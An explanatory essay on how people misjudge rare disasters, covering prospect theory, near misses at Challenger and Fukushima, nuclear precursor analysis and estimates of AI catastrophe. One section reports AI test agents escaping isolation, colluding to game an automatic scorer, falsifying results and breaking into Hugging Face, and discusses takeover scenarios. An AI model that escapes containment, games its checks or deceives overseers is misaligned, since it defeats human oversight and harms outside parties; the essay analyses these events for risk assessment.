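People tend to give too much weight to small probabilities they see on paper. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked 72 people to choose between losing 5 for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, but 83% chose to lose 5, which is roughly what people do when they buy insurance. When they changed the losses to gains, 72% preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 over a certain gain of 5, as people do when they buy a lottery ticket.

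In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight *w* that people give to a stated probability *p*:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ, which describes how strongly people distort probabilities, at 0.69 for losses. At that value, a stated chance of 1% counts in a decision as about 4%, and 1 in 1,000 as about 1 in 120. A 50% chance counts as 45%, so only small probabilities are exaggerated.

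It would be a mistake to apply this formula to probabilities as small as those in a reactor study, because the choices it is based on involved probabilities of 1% or more. For a probability of one in a million, it gives a weight about 70 times the probability itself. Kahneman and Tversky had warned in 1979 that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted". Someone who reads "one in a million" may therefore worry far too much or treat the risk as zero, and the theory does not predict which.

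### When the outcome is dreadful

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that strong emotion makes people attend to how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. One of his main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people what they would pay to avoid either a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

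| To avoid | A 1% chance | A 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People offered 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing the money as to avoid a 1% chance, so their offers at least rose substantially with the probability. They offered less than one and a half times as much to avoid a 99% chance of the shock as to avoid a 1% chance. The shocks were hypothetical, so the experiment measured what people said they would pay. It still shows that neglecting probability can lead people to pay too much or too little, because someone who pays almost the same at 1% and 99% is likely to overpay at 1% and underpay at 99%.

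Sunstein worries that voters in this state of mind will demand expensive protection from very unlikely dangers. Dread of radiation might also help explain why so many people left the area around Three Mile Island, although the conflicting advice alone could have made them leave.

People can be just as insensitive to the size of a disaster. In one study, participants would give $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. A planner with that habit will spend too little on the larger of two equally likely disasters. Dread can make someone overreact to the idea of a meltdown even though they hardly distinguish one that kills a hundred people from one that kills a hundred thousand.

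### When the story is a good one

Adding details to a prediction can only make it less likely, since more things have to come true, but it often makes the prediction seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

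The best-known version of the test describes a woman called Linda, who sounds like a feminist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) reports that 85% of people chose the second answer in the original study and 58% in a later replication. The error rate in the replication fell to 33% with a small reward for the right answer, and to 17% when people could talk it over with two others. The mistake is common, but planners who work in a group and care about the answer should make it less often.

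Conversely, people underrate disasters that could come about in many different ways. Davies and Roy-Stang describe an experiment in which people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90% red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Most preferred the first bet, which wins 48% of the time, to the second, which wins 52%. They overestimated the chance that a series of likely draws would all succeed and underestimated the chance that at least one of several unlikely draws would.

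A planner may greatly overestimate the chance of a terrorist attack on a plant when it is described in detail, yet greatly underestimate the same plant's combined risk from many ordinary faults that nobody has described. Breaking an event into its parts can also make people think it is more likely, which matters when designing scenario exercises.

### Which error to expect

The experiments suggest fairly definite conditions for each error:

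| People tend to underrate a rare disaster when | People tend to overrate a rare disaster when |
|---|---|
| they have learned about it from a short, uneventful experience | they read a small probability, of around 1%, in a description |
| they can think of no similar case | a similar case is recent or widely reported |
| they believe that they control the outcome | the outcome is frightening and easy to picture |
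| it could come about in many separate ways | somebody has told them one detailed story of how it would happen |

Several conditions often apply at once, and no formula combines them. An experienced plant operator usually fits the left-hand column, while a newspaper reader in the week after an accident usually fits the right-hand one, so the two may disagree even if they have seen the same report.

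### Does any of this apply to AI?

Davies and Roy-Stang describe about twenty biases and suggest how each could distort decisions about advanced AI. Many of their examples show how a bias could make people either underrate or overrate the danger. Developers could underrate the risk of human extinction because nobody can remember such an event, but somebody who has just watched a film about killer robots may overrate it. A run of successful AI products could hide the risk of a rare and very large harm, but a few publicised failures could persuade people that the technology is uncontrollable when those failures were unusual or have since been fixed.

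Normalcy bias may lead people to expect that AI will cause no great disruption because their lives have not been disrupted before. Even somebody who knows about AI-generated voices may fail to prepare for a call that imitates a relative asking for money. For large emergencies, a recommended approach from *The continuity principle* (Omer and Alon, 1994) starts with acknowledging the chance of disaster and drawing up clear plans in advance.

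All of this is inference from research on other subjects. Davies and Roy-Stang reviewed existing studies and collected no new data on people who plan for AI, but they propose tests. In one, volunteers would play a game alongside AI systems that obey their instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, then rate how much control they had. Ratings well above the true figures would be evidence of an illusion of control. Another would check whether people think a named company is more likely to create human-level AI this century than anyone at all, including that company.

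*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) states more firmly that organisations tend to underestimate AI risks. It argues that teams have reasons to call a risk manageable, since a high rating can delay a launch or require more spending. Murphy and Matthews rely mostly on general research on judgement and on past failures, such as the pricing algorithm that cost the property company Zillow $304 million. Such failures show that some assessments were too optimistic, but not that assessments usually are, because nobody collects the projects where assessors worried too much. The paper proposes replacing overall guesses with 64 factors that an organisation can observe, such as whether anyone has tested a system for biased decisions. This could well make assessments more consistent, though somebody still has to choose the factors.

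There is some direct evidence that AI researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 published researchers in 2023. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year gap suggests that these experts did not have a settled forecast to report. It doesn't show which date is more accurate, and most of the researchers surveyed do not plan for disasters.

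People who plan for AI failures probably make some of the same errors as everyone else. An engineer who has watched a system work well every day for a year may underrate rare failures, while a policy adviser who has spent the year reading detailed accounts of AI takeovers may overrate them. Researchers have done much less to measure how large these errors are or which of them dominates.

### Does a biased opponent mean a high risk?

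People who worry about AI often attribute their opponents' calm to normalcy bias, and the opponents attribute the worry to a taste for science fiction. Either explanation could be correct without showing how large the risk is, because people can believe something true for a bad reason. Such accusations are also too easy to make, because there are enough known biases to explain any opinion. Davies and Roy-Stang note that researchers have identified more than 200.

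Evidence of bias makes a person's opinion less informative, just as a fault makes a thermometer's reading less informative. If a thermometer is unreliable, the sensible response is to ignore it and look for other evidence about the temperature, not to conclude that the room must be hot because the thermometer reads cold. Only somebody who has checked it and found that it reads five degrees low can add five degrees to the reading.

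Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000, and a critic replies that developers are optimists. Even if that is true, the real chance might be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50. To choose between those figures, the critic needs either separate evidence about the accident or a record of how far off this developer's past estimates were.

Teams can build such a record for ordinary events. Davies and Roy-Stang recommend that AI organisations write down their predictions and reasons, and check the predictions later. If events that a team gave a 5% chance happen 10% of the time, a manager has good reason to double the team's next 5% estimate. Learning the same thing about the team's estimates of 1 in 10,000 would take thousands of predictions.

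## Why do organisations treat near misses as reassurance?

A *near miss*, or precursor, is an event that would have become an accident if at least one more thing had gone wrong. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so planners who have no disasters to study could learn a lot from them. But organisations often become more confident after a near miss because nothing terrible happened.

### The seals on the Space Shuttle

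Morton Thiokol built the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. From 1981, engineers who inspected used boosters sometimes found that hot gas had eroded a ring, and later that gas had blown past one. In January 1986 gas burned through a joint on *Challenger*, and the crew of seven died.

Feynman looked at how officials had justified flying with eroded seals. On an earlier flight, erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. In a test, engineers had found that a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. Officials therefore claimed "a safety factor of three".

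Feynman objected that a safety factor is spare strength for unexpected loads and flaws. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Engineers had not designed the O-rings to erode, so the erosion showed that they did not understand the joint.

Officials also had a formula, fitted to test data, for predicting erosion. Some measurements were twice what the formula gave, so a ring with a predicted loss of one third could easily lose two thirds. The strength of the gas jet depended on unpredictable holes in the joint's putty.

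Feynman found that NASA had loosened its standards for the main engines in a similar way. The original rule allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA dropped the factor of two and set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the point at which inspectors had first found cracks. It was then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. In later tests, cracks appeared after 1,150 seconds.

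Estimates of the chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail varied as widely as estimates for the whole Shuttle. NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000, while the NASA engineers who reported to them said 1 in 300. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the history of these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called the pattern *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually accept a departure from the design or the rules because no disaster has followed.

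On her account, engineers find damage that the design did not allow for, analyse it and conclude that the part still has some margin. They then treat that amount of damage as acceptable. The next flight lands safely, which seems to confirm the analysis. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with the damage they last accepted rather than with the original design.

Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that engineers had taken part in accepting the erosion. She rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, which also had the worst leak past a seal. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Flying with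 damaged seals had become normal by then, so anyone who wanted to stop flying had to prove that the next flight was dangerous.

Feynman was harsher on the managers, writing that they exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", though he left open whether they were trying to convince others or themselves. This matters for prevention because punishment may deter people from gambling deliberately but will do little to change the behaviour of those who think they are following the rules. A limit that managers cannot loosen without outside approval could help in either case.

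### What a near miss should do to an estimate

Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a joint is sound. A sound joint would show erosion on 1 flight in 100 and never burn through. A marginal one would show erosion on 25 flights in 100 and burn through on another 2. The chance of a burn-through on the next flight is therefore 10% of 2%, or 0.2%.

The next flight lands safely, but with an eroded seal. An analyst who records only that there was no burn-through will slightly lower the estimated risk of one. But erosion is 25 times as likely with a marginal joint as with a sound one. An analyst who takes it into account will raise the chance that the joint is marginal from 10% to 74%, and the chance of a burn-through on the next flight to about 1.5%, seven times the earlier estimate.

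A near miss can contain some good news. If a pump fails and its backup starts, that is evidence that the backup works. But it is weak evidence, since even a backup that fails half the time will start the other half.

### The lucky manager

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Their participants, who included students and NASA staff, read about a fictional manager of an uncrewed space mission. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings:

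- The spacecraft worked without trouble.
- The flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of where the Sun happened to be.
- The flaw caused the same problem, and the spacecraft was lost because the Sun was in the wrong place.

The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, but participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss. An organisation that judges its managers this way will tend to promote those who have been lucky.

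In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, although the stated odds of damage were the same for everyone. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that near misses made the danger feel smaller without changing what people thought the odds were.

These were short exercises on paper, and a real engineering team has more time and more at stake. The effect also depends on how the near miss is described. In a 2012 study with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people took fewer precautions against hurricanes after a near miss that looked like a successful escape, but more after one that showed how close the damage had come. An incident report that opens with "no harm resulted" may therefore lead readers to take fewer precautions.

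### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

In 2008 engineers working for the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) used a 2002 government assessment of where large earthquakes could occur to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The plant's defences assumed a tsunami of less than half that height. TEPCO's managers asked a committee of civil engineers to study the question and built no new defences while they waited. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

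In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade" and concluded that TEPCO and its regulators could have foreseen and prevented it. TEPCO's report that year described the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate as a trial calculation without an established scientific basis, but a reform group inside the company later conceded that TEPCO could have prepared better.

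Japanese courts were more sympathetic to the managers than the commission had been. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives, after lower courts had found the 2002 assessment too uncertain to make such a tsunami foreseeable. In a separate 2022 case, it found the government not liable, partly because a seawall designed for the estimated tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight protection for the plant's equipment could have worked.

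The courts' point about seawalls is reasonable, but it does not justify doing nothing for three years. Waterproofing the backup generators would have helped against many different floods. As with *Challenger*, the people who were worried had the burden of proof because there had been no earlier disaster.

The same tsunami caused a near miss a few kilometres away at Fukushima Daini. One of that plant's four external power lines survived, and its operators managed to prevent core damage (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*). A count of meltdowns alone would not show how close Daini came to one.

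### Can organisations learn to avoid such accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the Three Mile Island accident, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are *complex*, so small failures combine in unexpected ways, and *tightly coupled*, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding safeguards can make such a system more complex. Perrow also thought warnings look clear mainly in hindsight, because operators have seen similar signals many times without an accident.

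Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict him, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These *high-reliability organisations* ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks, letting the people with the most knowledge take charge in an emergency, and treating small errors as signs of larger trouble.

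The dispute is hard to settle by counting accidents, because Perrow did not say how often they should happen. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked instead at near misses in the control of American nuclear weapons, which had never produced an accidental detonation or war. He found many near misses, and found that the organisations involved tended to hide or explain away errors. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better. La Porte and his colleagues replied that they had never claimed any organisation could be free of accidents.

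Sagan's evidence shows that a good safety record does not prove that an organisation is learning from its errors, but it leaves open whether organisations can learn. The American nuclear industry has tried to do so more systematically than most.

### Turning near misses into probabilities

In 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could be much worse elsewhere. Nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

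The Lewis committee had already asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study such events. The agency set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979 (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). Its analysts use the event trees of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They take the failures in an actual event as given and calculate the chance that others would have followed and damaged the core.

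NRC analysts begin with reports that plants must file by law. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 165 such reports in 2024, of which screeners passed 24 on for analysis. These produced nine precursors, and an inspection finding added a tenth. In general, an event counts as a precursor if it carried at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) calls a precursor *significant* if that chance was at least 1 in 1,000, and the agency reports those events to Congress.

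The imaginary plant used earlier to illustrate PRA, with its main pump, two backups and a fire hose, can also illustrate this calculation. Suppose twenty such plants run for ten years, or 200 reactor-years, and the main pumps stop 20 times. One of those times, a backup pump also fails. The chance that the other backup would have failed too is about 5%, because about 5% of backup failures have a cause that affects both pumps. The fire hose has a 10% chance of coming too late, so the chance that the other backup would have failed and the hose would have come too late is about 0.5%.

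At another plant, an inspector finds that both backups have been out of action for 30 days, although the main pump ran throughout. At a rate of one stop in ten years, the main pump had about a 0.8% chance of stopping in that time. Multiplying this by the same 10% gives 0.08%.

| Event | Number | Chance of core damage, each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pump stops, nothing else is wrong | 19 | 5 in a million | 0.0001 |
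| Main pump stops and one backup fails | 1 | 5 in 1,000 | 0.0051 |
| Both backups out of action for 30 days | 1 | 8 in 10,000 | 0.0008 |
| Total | | | 0.0060 |

Dividing the total by 200 reactor-years gives a core damage frequency of about 1 in 33,000 per year. If the owners had counted only accidents, they would have found none, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 1.5% per year.

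The precursor estimate is about sixty times the plants' own PRA figure of one in 2 million per year. The difference may be bad luck, since at the PRA's rate of one failure in 1,000 demands, there was only about a 4% chance of a backup failing in 20 stops. Or the pumps may be less reliable than the PRA assumes. Either way, the owners have a reason to check the pumps before any core melts.

### What the first results showed

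Minarick and Kukielka (1982) wrote the first precursor report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, which covered American reactors from 1969 to 1979. They screened about 19,400 event reports and found 169 precursors. They judged 52 of them significant by the standards of the time, and about 38% of those involved human error.

Sattison gives the resulting estimate as 2.3 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one in 430. That is about forty times the Reactor Safety Study's figure of one in 17,000. But Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of the estimate. The report's preface also warned that the estimate could be two or three times too low or ten to a hundred times too high, a range that includes the older figure.

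For 1980 and 1981, the estimate fell to about 1 in 6,000. The earlier rate was roughly seven times higher even with Three Mile Island excluded, so the absence of one accident probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Sattison warns against inferring longer-term trends from the reports, because the NRC kept changing its selection rules and models.

The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. An organisation that tracks only the number of its near misses could therefore report steady improvement while overlooking the events that carry most of the risk.

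The method has several weaknesses:

- **It depends on the risk model.** Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the American precursors from 2000 to 2010 that carried more than a negligible risk.
- **Some events are too difficult to calculate.** Sattison notes that the 1990 report listed 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that analysts could not practically assess.
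- **It can count too much.** Analysts treat observed failures as certain but observed successes as if they could have gone the other way. Wheatley and colleagues also object to giving Three Mile Island a probability of 1, since the stuck valve might have closed.
- **It comes after the event.** In 2002 inspectors at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking coolant had corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC later calculated a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage from this and other faults at the plant, but the programme had not prevented the plant's staff from tolerating signs of the leak for years.

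Precursor analysis therefore does not eliminate normalisation of deviance, but it makes an event harder to dismiss as harmless, because someone outside the plant has to quantify its risk.

### The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is an AI model that uses a computer to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had disabled certain safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities.

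There had been earlier signs of trouble. The technical report describes agents unexpectedly communicating with each other in May and causing an outage in early July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

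This resembles the start of the process Vaughan described, since OpenAI's staff saw a departure from the design, but testing continued. However, the Shuttle's seals eroded over four years, while these warnings came within about two months. It is also unclear whether anyone at OpenAI cited the harmless outcome in May as proof that the tests were safe, as NASA's officials had done with earlier flights.

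METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

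Hugging Face's investigators had instead believed the intruders were looking for the test's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR's account of the motive is probably better, because its team could read the agents' reasoning. But METR warns that some activity was missing from its data, and that it had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says any removal important to its conclusions is noted.

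The only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets related to such tests. But if the aim was to contain the agents, the incident was an accident rather than a near miss, because they escaped and entered another company's systems. It was a near miss only for some larger harm, and people disagree about how close that harm came to happening.

### Two readings of the same incident

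Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, sees the attack as a precursor of something much worse. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that she had expected a few agents trying to steal answers, but found hundreds cooperating on long projects. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the attack felt to her more than halfway to an AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company within another six months, and that later groups may be better at hiding their actions.

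Others think OpenAI simply failed to contain its test. One reader of Cotra's post suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and another asked why OpenAI had not used computers with no outside connection. Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, blamed the company's culture and dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He still expects such incidents to become more frequent without better safeguards, so his view is not reassuring.

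Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero". Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is a personal judgement and that the July incident does not show how likely a future catastrophe is.

Cotra's "more than halfway" is not a probability either. Suppose a takeover requires eight steps and the agents have shown they can complete four. The chance of completing the other four is about 6% if each has a 50% chance of success, but 1 in 10,000 if each has a 10% chance. An NRC analyst would estimate these probabilities from an event tree and years of failure data, but there is no agreed event tree for an AI takeover.

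Evidence about the causes could still help to decide between the readings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They should also ask whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances. The two readings predict different answers:

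| Question | If it was a containment error | If it was a precursor | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do escapes stop after repairs? | Mostly | No, they take new forms | California alleges another escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security |
| Do they happen only with safeguards off? | Yes | No | Safeguards were reduced in July, and OpenAI says those in its products would have flagged the attack |
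| Do agents try to deceive people? | No | Yes | METR found small falsifications in about 7% of transcripts, aimed at the automatic scorer |
| Did training encourage the behaviour? | No | Yes | OpenAI now blames misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks |

The last row matters most for prevention. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. If training rewards agents for getting a high score by any available means, stronger isolation will contain their tendency to do so but not remove it.

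Ordinary mistakes, including impossible tasks and weak isolation, seem to explain how the agents got as far as they did, but not why hundreds of them cooperated in an attack that they recognised was outside their assigned task. Defending the company, an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. If that is right, the cause is probably something the laboratories share, such as the way they train their models, rather than one company's error.

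### Counting incidents and pausing

California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The higher figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the complaint also describes access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

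The total is weak evidence about the risk. Most of the 80 could be trivial, just as 72 of the NRC's 74 recent precursors accounted for only about a third of the danger. It is also unclear how many tests OpenAI ran, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate.

Sattison lists what a precursor programme needs, including consistent rules for choosing events, protection for people who report honestly, and risk models good enough to show what could have happened next. AI developers could adopt the rules and protections now. Without such risk models, they could still rank incidents by simpler criteria, such as how many safeguards failed, which one stopped the agents, and whether a person or luck was responsible for stopping them.

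OpenAI has responded to the July incident with action as well as reassurance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident "a complete mistake" and said that a quarter of its product engineers had moved to security work, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

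An organisation can stop work to fix one fault without changing how its people respond to the next. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after the *Challenger* accident and redesigned the booster joints. It then came to accept foam falling from the fuel tank as routine, until a foam strike led to the loss of *Columbia* in 2003.

Altman also defended releasing AI systems in stages, arguing that some risks appear only under real conditions. That approach relies on small failures to reveal dangers, so it is safe only if developers stop when a failure occurs. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

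## How is the probability of an AI catastrophe estimated?

An engineer assessing a power grid can list its generators, transformers and circuit breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates using the fault and event trees developed for reactors. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method doesn't work for modern AI. A large language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can separate them into parts that each do one job, as a circuit breaker does, so there are no component failures to count. Developers also keep changing the model. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing it to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

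Analysts also lack a fixed list of ways a general-purpose AI system can fail. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that classical probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) assumes that analysts can specify most failures in advance. A reactor analyst, for example, can start from a broken pipe or a power cut. Some AI failures are also hard to notice, because wrong answers can look right.

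Researchers have neither failure rates nor a complete list of failures, so they estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from loosely similar past cases, the opinions of experts and forecasters, or models that divide one scenario into steps.

### Comparing AI with earlier arrivals

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. For each class he made several estimates of the chance of human extinction over fifty years:

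| Reference class | What he counted | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligent species | Species that died out after humans or other capable animals arrived | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Earlier inventions that might have caused extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Defective products | Recalled cars and meat, withdrawn drugs | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
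| Existing AI systems | Critical incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, bioterrorism | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest.

The species class, a common analogy in arguments about AI, has the most alarming figures. It includes many extinct animals, but most of the evidence comes from the arrival of one species, humans. If humans were unusually destructive, adding more animals they drove extinct would not make the class more reliable. Freitas-Groff tried to allow for this by adjusting some of the rates and including island birds killed off by invasive mammals.

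The figures for inventions depend on how finely an analyst divides the history of technology. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, whose estimate falls as the number of cases without an extinction rises. Counting seven broad categories of dangerous invention gives about 6%, while counting 81 separate inventions from the same history gives 0.6%.

Estimates based on other extinction threats are low partly because asteroids and exploding stars do not act on purpose. Freitas-Groff notes that AGI might, which would make it more dangerous, but that the case for AGI risk is also more speculative than the case for asteroid risk. He describes the calculation from current AI incidents as a "tenuous and poor fit" because it extrapolates from a record of much smaller harms to human extinction.

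The method of averaging matters almost as much as the choice of class. A few high estimates can raise an ordinary average sharply, but they have less influence on a geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together and takes a root. Switching to the geometric mean lowers the species figure from 6.7% to 0.5% and the product figure from 2.3% to 0.06%. Freitas-Groff's overall estimates for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. He calls the work rough, and at least one figure must be wrong, because the geometric mean for existing AI systems is higher than the highest estimate in that class.

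He also estimated the share of humanity's present resources that AGI might come to control, with averages of 16% to 26%. These figures are much higher than the chance of extinction, but they measure a different outcome. Governments and companies already control a large share of the world's resources, and few people would call that a catastrophe. Anyone quoting "the risk from AI" therefore has to say which outcome they mean.

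Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing the class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. Both points seem right, though reference classes cannot establish which figure is correct. A reader can ask someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% why AI should resemble the arrival of humans, or someone who puts it at 1 in 20,000 why AI should resemble an asteroid.

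### Asking experts and forecasters

Researchers can also ask people who have thought about the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

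According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the tournament's organisers had hoped discussion would bring the groups together, but it did not. If the groups had disagreed only because each knew facts the other lacked, months of exchanging arguments should have narrowed the gap. More likely, they gave different weight to the same arguments.

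There are reasons to discount both groups' estimates. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers, which could raise the experts' median estimate. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and may assume too readily that things will stay much as they are.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on three tests:

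| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

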